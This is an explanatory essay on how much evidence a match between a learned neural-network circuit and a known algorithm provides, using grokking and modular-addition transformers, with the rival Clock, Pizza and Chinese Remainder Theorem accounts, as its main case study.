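# How surprised should we be when learned circuits match human-designed algorithms

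## What a match between a network and a known algorithm can show

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the internals of trained neural networks to find out how they compute their outputs. Researchers often report finding something people already knew, such as a trigonometric identity in a network that has learned to add numbers, a copying rule in one that continues text, or a picture of the board in one that follows a board game. A *match* is a report that part of a network corresponds to an algorithm or description people already had. How surprising a match is depends on what else the network might have learned, and on what the researchers would have reported in that case.

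### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero). The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the numbers the neurons produce, called *activations*, depend on the input.

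During training, a program adjusts a network's weights, starting from random values. It runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then calculates, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in that direction. *Gradient descent* repeats this process many thousands of times. The loss depends on the outputs, and often on a penalty for large weights, so two networks that compute the right answers in different ways can have the same loss. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of training as a set of parameters that implement algorithms, with different parts of the network learning different steps. The people who designed the training almost never know what those algorithms are.

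Interpretability researchers mostly study transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A small one is enough to show the parts. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 makes 2. Their clock had 59 hours. A transformer takes in a sequence of *tokens*, which may be words, fragments of words or, in this case, whole numbers. The *embedding* assigns each token its own vector (a list of numbers), which training adjusts along with everything else. From then on each position in the sequence carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

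vector after a layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a query vector for the current position, and a key and a value vector for each position it can draw on. It then outputs a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to positions whose keys better match the query. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) applies the weighted sums and nonlinear function of an ordinary network to each position separately. The transformer converts the final vector into *logits*, one score for each possible output. The addition network has 59 logits, and its answer is the number with the highest score.

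The running sum makes the network easier to understand because it lets researchers split the computation into separate contributions from each head and each MLP layer, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

### Circuits and how researchers test them

A *circuit* is a part of a network (neurons, attention heads and the weights between them) that researchers think carries out one computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes some of the best-known examples, from the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of its neurons respond to curves at one orientation, and one can more or less see the algorithm in their weights. The weights from simpler curve-detecting neurons are strongly positive along the shape of the curve, so a bit of curve in the right place at each point increases the later neuron's activation.

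Researchers usually have to propose a *reading*, an account of what algorithm the network carries out, and then test it. A reading is *faithful* if it correctly describes the network's internal computation as well as its output. It is *identifiable* if the evidence rules out every rival reading, which is much harder to show.

Researchers mostly rely on three experiments to test for a match. One is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property from the network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If a simple probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information can be decoded from the activations. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, since later layers may ignore it. Barez and colleagues also warn that the probe may have picked up a correlated property instead.

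*Ablation* goes further because it interferes with the network. The researcher removes a component, or replaces its output with zero or an average, and checks how the network's behaviour changes. If the network can no longer add, the component was probably necessary for addition. If the network can still add, the component may still have been doing the addition before the ablation, with another part taking over afterwards.

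In *patching*, a researcher replaces an activation with one from another input. Suppose a network performs ordinary addition, and someone runs it on 4 + 5 and on 4 + 9, then copies one head's activation from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from 9 towards 13, that activation carried information about the second number and the network used it. To test a whole circuit, the researcher patches everything *outside* it with activations from other inputs. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient to produce it. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. Even a well-tested match therefore tends to leave part of the behaviour unexplained.

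What a match shows also depends on where the researcher starts. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which starts from the parts of a network and tries to work out their roles, from concept-based work, which starts from a role and looks for parts that fill it. Training a probe to find a chessboard in a network is concept-based work. The probe may or may not find one, but it will not reveal another way of keeping track of the game.

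### The universality hypothesis

Much of the interest in matches comes from the *universality hypothesis*. It is the third of three claims that Olah and colleagues labelled speculative in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. On this view, different networks trained on similar tasks should end up with the same internal parts.

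Researchers already accepted that the first layer of an image network learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a given orientation. Olah's team also found curve detectors in four different architectures, and saw some low-level features recur in networks trained on a different set of photographs. They called this evidence for universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features, anecdotal. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a sort of periodic table of visual features and reuse it on every new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models to study and hope these stopped changing every year.

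Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that networks converge on the same algorithms, from a strong one, that their internal representations converge too. They find the weak claim better supported.

Universality means that different networks learn the same procedure, and it can occur with or without a match to an algorithm people already know. Every network trained on some task might converge on a procedure that no person has ever written down. Or one network might learn the textbook method because of its random starting weights, while others trained on the same task learn something else. So even a solid match in one network is little evidence about the next one unless some degree of universality holds as well.

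Zhong and colleagues asked whether networks trained on well-understood algorithmic tasks reliably rediscover the known algorithms, as earlier studies of curve detection, sequence copying and modular arithmetic had suggested. Some of their networks used a familiar method for modular addition, but others used a method nobody had described. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that this counts against universality.

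### Predicted, recognised or fitted

A match is cleanest when somebody derives the human description before looking inside the network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated training data from a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits a token at each move. An ideal observer cannot see the state, but can estimate how probable each one is and update that estimate after every token. Each estimate is three probabilities that sum to one, so it is a point in a triangle. For this process, the mathematics of optimal prediction implies that the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

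They then trained a transformer on the tokens, used linear regression to look for a plane in its 64-dimensional activations that matched the predicted points, and found the fractal. Because they were looking for that exact shape, regression might have produced it from any data. To test this, they shuffled which point belonged to which input, kept the fractal as the target, and ran the regression again. Every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. Fitting on 20% of the data and testing on the other 80% also gave nearly the same picture as the full fit. These checks make it hard to attribute the shape to luck or to the method, but the regression is still a probe, so it cannot by itself establish that the network relies on these estimates.

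More often, researchers recognise known mathematics in a network after the fact. The trigonometry in the modular addition networks is old, yet Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood the networks' strategy only in retrospect. Nobody devised the trigonometry to fit the networks, which counts in favour of the match. But researchers have so much known mathematics to choose from that they have a fair chance of finding something that looks similar.

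The loosest kind of match is one where somebody writes a description to fit the circuit. Olah's team found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. The neurons puzzled the team at first. The team then named them high-low frequency detectors and suggested that they help to find the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. Nobody had such a description beforehand, and the risk in writing one afterward is that, with enough freedom in the wording, some description will fit almost any neuron.

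Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters in itself that a hypothesis came before the evidence. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the positions. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes's answer seems the most useful here. He held that the date adds nothing, but that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some independent ground, while one tailored to the data may have none. Colin Howson added that tailoring is not always a fault. If someone draws many tickets from an urn, with replacement, and uses them to estimate the share of black ones, the estimate is tailored to the data but still good, because the background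 model leaves only one number to adjust.

By that standard, a fitted description can be useful, but only if it leaves little room for adjustment or makes new predictions that could fail. Olah and colleagues observe that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For the curve detectors, they set all the weights by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals.

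### Two reasons not to be surprised

A match between a network and a known algorithm is less of a discovery when theory predicts it, but it is also more likely to be real. For example, researchers now expect to find edge detectors in the first layer of an image network, and they don't doubt that the detectors are there. Theory gives reasons to expect results like this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of attempts to explain training mathematically, points to regularities that many natural images share, such as sparsity and structure at several scales. It also cites proofs that gradient descent drives different simplified networks towards similar representations.

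However, according to the survey, interpretability researchers prompted some of the theory, including the work on why networks trained on algebraic tasks come to use sine and cosine waves. A theory built to explain a match gives that match less independent support than a theory that existed beforehand. It can still be right, and it can make predictions about networks that nobody has examined yet.

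A match may also be unsurprising because the researchers would have reported it whatever the network had learned, which weakens the match as evidence. Under the severity requirement, which the philosopher Mayo describes in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. A probe flexible enough to extract a chessboard from random noise does not meet that requirement, and researchers have measured how often some methods fail in this way. Comparisons between networks have a similar weakness, since the survey of deep learning theory reports that their apparent convergence depends heavily on the similarity measure used.

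People run these two complaints together ("well, of course they found that"), although they pull in opposite directions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, keeps them apart. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test, and the same figures can be used for a network, though no study measured them. Suppose the prior odds that a network uses a certain known algorithm are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If it does, researchers have a 0.9 chance of reporting a match. If it does not, they have a 0.3 chance of reporting one anyway, which is their *false positive rate*. A reported match multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, giving 3 to 4, a probability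 of about 43%. The network is therefore still more likely not to use the algorithm. Out of 100 such networks, researchers would correctly report a match in 18 of the 20 that use the algorithm and mistakenly report one in 24 of the other 80.

If controls like the shuffled regression cut the false positive rate from 0.3 to 0.03, a reported match multiplies the odds by 30, and the probability rises to 88%. The table adds two cases, one where theory had already given the algorithm a 50% probability and one where the method reports a match whether or not there is one.

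| Illustrative case | Odds before | Chance of report if real | Chance of report if not | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 1 to 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Strong controls | 1 to 4 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 88% |
| Weak controls, theory expects the match | 1 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Method reports a match regardless | 1 to 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

Theoretical reasons to expect a particular algorithm raise the prior odds that the network uses it, and so raise the final odds. A method that would report a match whether or not the network uses the algorithm doesn't change the odds. The chance of a mistaken report is also high if a different algorithm would have produced the same probe results and patching effects, however carefully the researchers ran the experiments.

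In practice, the false positive rate is the hard number to estimate. Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers never compare their method with simple baselines such as random activations. Without such a comparison, a reader has little idea whether to put 0.3 or 0.03 into the formula.

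## Modular addition and the trigonometric algorithm

Researchers should find it easier to avoid a mistaken report when a network is small enough that they can inspect every weight and run it on every possible input. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined such a network, which had learned to add modulo 113, and concluded that it did so by rotating around a circle.

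### A network that generalises late

The task is clock-face addition again, with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112, so there are 12,769 pairs. The team trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network receives three tokens (the first number, the second number and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. The tokens are only labels, with nothing to mark 51 as the neighbour of 50, so the network has to learn from the examples how the 113 symbols relate.

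The network trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through all the training pairs. It soon got every training pair right and nearly every test pair wrong, as expected if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the test pairs climbed to almost 100%, although it had seen no new examples.

Researchers call this late jump *grokking*. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, and some people suspected a quirk of transformers until others found it in different kinds of network. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) note in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* that grokking goes away if the model size, the amount of data or the weight decay (the penalty for large weights) isn't right. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, networks that saw 10% or 20% of the pairs never generalised within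 the 40,000 epochs, while those that saw 60% or more generalised immediately. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network kept memorising.

### Adding by rotation

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle. To add two numbers, one turns from 0 by the first and then by the second. A full turn is 113 steps, so going past 0 removes 113 from the total.

The network does this on several circles at once. On each, it places the number n at k × n steps from the top, where k is a whole number called the circle's frequency. Neighbouring numbers are then k steps apart, and counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle k times. The network the team studied most closely used five frequencies, called its *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

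For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 700 steps, or 22 steps past six full turns. The number 80 is at 1,120 steps, or 103 steps past nine full turns. Adding the positions 22 and 103 gives 125, which is 12 steps past a full turn. The number 17 is also at position 12, since 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12.

The network represents each position on a circle as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The angle between neighbouring numbers at frequency k is w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps.

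1. The embedding converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these using the angle-sum identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
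4. The network adds up these scores over the key frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

At frequency 14, the coordinates in the example are (0.341, 0.940) for 50 and (0.849, −0.528) for 80. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, which is the cosine for a position of 12 steps.

Step 1 is easier than it sounds because the embedding is a lookup table, and 113 sines are no harder to store than any other 113 numbers. Step 3 is also easy because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input and can be fixed weights. Step 2 is hard because it requires multiplying two numbers that both depend on the input, and a network built mostly from weighted sums has no direct way to do that.

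One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 is only one step around the circle from the right answer, because 8 × 14 = 112, so it scores 0.998 against a perfect 1. At frequency 35, 25 is almost on the opposite side of the circle. The table gives the scores of four candidates for 50 + 80, with all frequencies weighted equally.

| Frequency | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
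|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The immediate neighbour, 18, does very badly. The closest competitors are 33 and 1, both 16 away from the right answer, and they still get only about half its score. (The real network gives frequencies 42 and 52 roughly one and a half times the weight of the others.)

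### What each piece of evidence tests

The first evidence was that everything in the network looked periodic, including the embedding, attention patterns, neurons and logits. The team measured this with a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list can be rewritten this way, so the result is informative only when a few waves are enough. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding had more than a negligible amount of only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

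Periodic embeddings are unlikely to arise by chance, but they show only that the network works with sinusoids, and it could be using them in some other way. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network without weight decay that began to generalise and then switched to memorising. Its embeddings were periodic, so someone who looked only at them might well have credited it with the trigonometric algorithm.

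At the other end of the network, Nanda and colleagues examined the matrix of weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. The matrix has approximately rank 10, and they could rebuild it from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with a leftover of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Again, this result alone establishes only that the weights are sinusoidal in the candidate answer c. It doesn't show whether the neurons have computed anything about a + b.

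The next check is more demanding. If the algorithm is right, the combined neuron activity that the output weights use for cos(wc) should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)), and likewise for the sines. Across the ten directions, that single term explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The check would have failed if the neurons had passed on waves in a and b separately, or products of them in the wrong proportions. The high percentages are therefore evidence for the result of step 2 and for the way step 3 uses it, but they don't show how the neurons computed that result.

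The team also tried to reproduce the logits from the formula. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), each with one fitted coefficient, explained 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits. With only five coefficients to adjust, there was very little room to tailor the formula to the data. This tests the whole algorithm, but only through its outputs, so another mechanism that produced the same logits would also pass.

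Most of the neurons appear to perform the remaining step, multiplication. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing only waves of a single frequency and products of two such waves explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula raised the loss by just 3%. Two of the attention heads also appear to multiply, since a head scales its values by attention weights, and the values and weights both depend on the input.

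It is less obvious how a ReLU neuron can multiply. Pearce's team explain it by imagining a neuron that squares its input. Its output (x + y)² would contain the product 2xy, and ReLU is close enough to squaring for this to work. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier write-up of the project, gives a numerical version. ReLU(0.5 + cos(kx) + cos(ky)) is approximately 0.71 + 0.695cos(kx) + 0.695cos(ky) + 0.43cos(kx)cos(ky), which contains a product and other terms that the network has to cancel or ignore. Nanda found this use of ReLU very surprising.

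These formulas describe what the neurons output. They are much weaker evidence that the network carries out the angle-sum identities as written, and other researchers later disputed this middle step.

The last line of evidence is ablation. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, but removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When the team kept only the ten directions of neuron activity that the output weights read, the loss halved. When they discarded those ten instead, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. In the strictest test, they kept only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons' activity, and the loss fell by 77%.

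The tests on the logits show that the answers depend on a few sinusoids. The tests on the neurons go further and show that the angle-sum terms are enough to produce the answers. But all of these tests edit activations that the network has already computed, so they can't show how the network produced the angle-sum terms. Nanda described the procedure on the podcast AXRP as running every input through the network and "then doing fiddling", and granted that it was reasonable to take issue with it.

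It is also a little odd for a description of a network to perform better than the network. The most likely explanation is that the original network still contains remnants of memorised answers, which the ablation removes. If so, the algorithm describes the useful part of the network and omits some of what the network does. The percentage changes in loss also matter less than they seem to, because the starting loss was only 0.00000024. Elsewhere the paper ignores a connection whose removal nearly quadruples the loss, which is reasonable because accuracy doesn't change.

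### Earlier checkpoints and other networks

The team worked out the algorithm from the finished network, then used it to study grokking. They defined two measures to track during training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies, and it indicates how much the network depends on rotation for answers it could also have memorised.

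For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall. The rotation circuit was already forming, but the memorised answers outweighed its output on the test pairs. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed most of what the network had memorised.

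This supports the algorithm better than another fit to the final weights would have, because the key frequencies mattered before the jump and might not have. However, the team had to know the final frequencies to compute either measure, and excluded loss assumes that memorisation is spread thinly over all the frequencies, which Nanda told AXRP was plausible but not entirely obvious. The measures also couldn't forecast when the jump would come.

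Barez and colleagues report that later work by Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit that differ in efficiency under weight decay. The theory predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on less data. This effect supports the account of two competing circuits, but it would occur with any sufficiently efficient generalising circuit, whether or not the circuit used trigonometry.

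Nanda and colleagues also looked for the algorithm in other networks. They trained four more from different random starting weights, and each had three or four key frequencies, mostly different ones. Removing the key frequencies made all four networks perform worse than chance. The team then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus, and concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised correctly used some variation of the algorithm.

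"Some variation" covers a fairly wide range. The cosine formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits of one network, 63.9% in those of another trained on 80% of the pairs, and between 84% and 92% in those of the two-layer networks. In some further networks, trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) instead of weight decay, the embeddings were no longer made up of a few frequencies. The tests were the same as before, so a network that reached similar scores through a different intermediate step would probably have counted as another success.

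Pearce's team first gave a tiny network the circle coordinates ready-made and found that it could add modulo 67 perfectly with five neurons and 20 parameters. They worked out why, then looked for the same pattern in a 24-neuron network without attention heads, trained from scratch, and found it at frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. Because they had the description before they examined the larger network, this is closer to a prediction, although the periodicity was well known by then. The match also depended on the set-up, since their simplest version of the network didn't generalise at all, even with weight decay, until they split at least one of its weight matrices into a product of two.

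### Whether anyone expected it

Nobody on the original project was looking for a trigonometric algorithm. Tom Lieberum, a co-author, built a stripped-down transformer that still grokked and noticed periodic patterns inside it. Nanda then studied the weights for a week and a half before working out the algorithm, and spent another week or two refining it. Nanda told AXRP that the algorithm was "emphatically not obvious in foresight", but said it now looked like the obvious way for a neural network to do modular addition. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also felt it was obvious once he saw it. This hindsight makes it hard to judge how surprised anyone should have been.

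Earlier papers on grokking had plotted the learned embeddings of the numbers and found circles, which hinted at the algorithm. A mathematician who saw those plots might have guessed that the network used rotation, since treating addition modulo n as rotation is standard in representation theory, which describes abstract structures using matrices. It would have been much harder to guess the whole procedure, which uses a handful of apparently arbitrary frequencies.

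The network uses the angle-sum identities, which are in textbooks, but its procedure for adding with them was new as far as Nanda knew. A programmer who needs to add modulo 113 would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large. The network instead scores 113 candidate answers with five cosines each. It is therefore only partly right to say, as people sometimes do, that the network rediscovered a textbook algorithm.

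The programmer's method of subtracting 113 when the total is too large also requires knowing how large the numbers are, but the network starts with 113 unordered labels. Sines and cosines may well be simpler for a system that can store arbitrary tables but can't easily multiply. Human habits are therefore a poor guide to how surprising the algorithm is.

A better guide would be whether someone could have derived the algorithm from the task alone. Nanda knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with it independently, and thought this showed that people who engage with the problem could be expected to arrive at it. Nanda and Lieberum mention a friend, presumably the same person, who found it "when exploring grokking", so the friend may have had a trained network to look at.

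## Rival accounts of the same modular addition networks

The tests that Nanda and colleagues ran did not establish how their network gets from separate waves for a and b to waves in a + b. Other researchers have since proposed several accounts of this step, and two teams came to opposite conclusions after examining the same trained networks.

### Averaging two points of the circle

Zhong and colleagues named the original algorithm the *Clock* because it adds angles as a clock hand does. As they described it, the Clock relies on the attention heads to multiply. To find out what a network would do without that ability, they trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had fixed attention weights, so its heads could only add the two embeddings with equal weight. Both models learned to place the numbers on circles and add them correctly,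 but Model A used a method they called the *Pizza*.

On each circle, with w again standing for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the Pizza has four steps.

1. The embedding places a and b on the circle, as in the Clock.
2. The network averages the two points. Their midpoint is
   cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))
   which usually lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle of the sum.
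3. The MLP layer doubles that angle, which gives
   |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b)))
4. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of
   |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))
   and the network adds up the scores from all its circles.

On a 12-hour dial, for example, 2 is at 60° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is at 75°, and doubling that angle gives 150°, which is 5 o'clock. The table also shows two other pairs with the same sum and one pair for which the method fails.

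| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 75° | 0.97 | 150° (5 o'clock) |
| 12 and 5 | 75° | 0.26 | 150° (5 o'clock) |
| 10 and 7 | 255° | 0.71 | 150° (5 o'clock) |
| 1 and 7 | none | 0 | none |

The midpoints of all the pairs that add up to 5 lie on one line through the centre, on either side of it. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices of a pizza, and doubling the angle turns both slices to face the same way. Doubling the angle is easier for a network than multiplying coordinates, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

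The Pizza's scores are the Clock's multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish their sums, which are 8, 10 and 12. A 59-hour dial has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close.

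Using several circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong's team tested this by removing circles from the embedding. With only one circle left, Model A got 32.8% of the answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference, and it got every answer right with three circles.

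The team also devised two metrics. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the embedding of a affect the logits in the same way as small changes to the embedding of b. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. *Distance irrelevance* compares the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference to its overall variation. A low value means that the logit depends mainly on how far apart the numbers are, as it should in a Pizza. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The team then isolated each of Model A's three main circles and fitted both formulas to the resulting logits. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 99%.

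Some of this evidence follows from the design of Model A. Its attention adds the two embeddings with equal weight, so the gradients must be nearly symmetric. The team also proved that any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of a and b contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) if it is symmetric in a and b. Once Model A had learned circular embeddings, its MLP layer could hardly have received anything but midpoints. For this reason the team defined the Pizza by the cosine factor in its outputs rather than by the circuit that computes them. This definition makes networks easy to classify but does not specify what happens inside the MLP layer.

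The results between the two designs were less predictable. Networks that mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions showed a fairly sharp boundary. Those with little learned attention scored as Pizzas and those with a lot scored as Clocks, and wider networks needed more learned attention to score as Clocks. Some networks near the boundary may use one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

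### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong's team had run the MLP layer on every input to check that it doubles the angle, but this did not explain how the layer does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an explanation in the weights of networks with constant attention. Each neuron mostly handles one frequency and has a phase, φ, that determines where on the circle it responds most strongly. Its output weights also form a wave, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' phases cover the circle roughly evenly.

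If a network had infinitely many such neurons, adding up their contributions would amount to computing an integral over all phases:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The half-angle on the left has become a full angle on the right. A real network has a limited number of neurons (512 here, shared among four frequencies), so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each neuron.

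This account can be checked against the weights as well as the outputs. In the network that Yip's team studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles differed from the integral by 3–5%. The team also used the account to calculate an upper bound on the error without running the network on every pair. The bound was 48–70%, depending on the frequency. This is loose, but any bound below 100% still rules something out. The team attributed the gap between the bound and the measured error to errors that cancel in ways they could not yet calculate efficiently. They then trained 150 more networks and found that the account described many of them well, but not all. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10%.

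When the team fitted both formulas to the complete logits of this supposed Pizza network, the Clock formula did better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. This was because most neurons also carry a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency. That wave contributes most to the correct answer when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza's own score vanishes, so the total is much more even. Zhong's team had noticed these extra circles, which they called accompanying pizzas, but thought they played little part in the final predictions. Isolating the main circles also removed the extra ones, which helps explain why the Pizza formula had fitted so well.

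A good fit to the logits is therefore weak evidence for either algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81% of their variance. The Clock's 75% on Model A is thus no more than one would expect from the overlap between the formulas. A network's outputs can also fit the Clock formula while its neurons average points, as Yip's network did.

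### Approximate cosets and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

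Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron tuned to it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. Because 67 is prime, no wave modulo 67 repeats until it has gone through all 67 numbers. At frequency 11, though, numbers that are six apart still get similar responses, and McCracken's team call a set of numbers with similar responses an *approximate coset*. On their account, each frequency gives higher scores to an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the output layer combines the frequencies until one candidate stands out. Unlike the original theorem, this method adds up scores and never rules a number out completely.

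The account rests on what the team call simple neurons, whose input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with no product of the two. The team trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and found that this formula described the first layer very well. In most training settings, they could replace the first-layer neurons with the formula and the network still added correctly. To describe the later layers of transformers, they also needed waves in a + b.

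They also worked out how many frequencies a network should need. If it chooses m frequencies at random from those available modulo n, and scores each candidate with a sum of cosines, the correct answer beats all the others by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a margin of 10% and a probability of 90%, this gives six frequencies for 113 numbers, eight for 1,130 numbers and only 13 for a million. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of n, as does the largest number of separate remainders that the Chinese Remainder Theorem can use. When the team trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of learned frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

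One-layer MLPs that receive the numbers as bare labels, without a trainable embedding, are an exception because they learn nearly all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken's team were the first to point out how to cause this change, but they could not explain it and acknowledged that such networks might be doing something significantly different that everyone had missed.

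### Discs, tori and the missing Clock

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by much the same team, makes a stronger claim about the first layer. It again starts from the simple neuron, whose two waves each have a phase, and proves two results about groups of these neurons that share a frequency. If the two phases match within every neuron, the inputs to the whole group depend on just two numbers, the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint (up to a factor of two). Plotted for every pair of a and b, these midpoints fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers, the separate coordinates of a and b, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions the plot cannot be a circle, which it would be if the attention heads had already added the angles.

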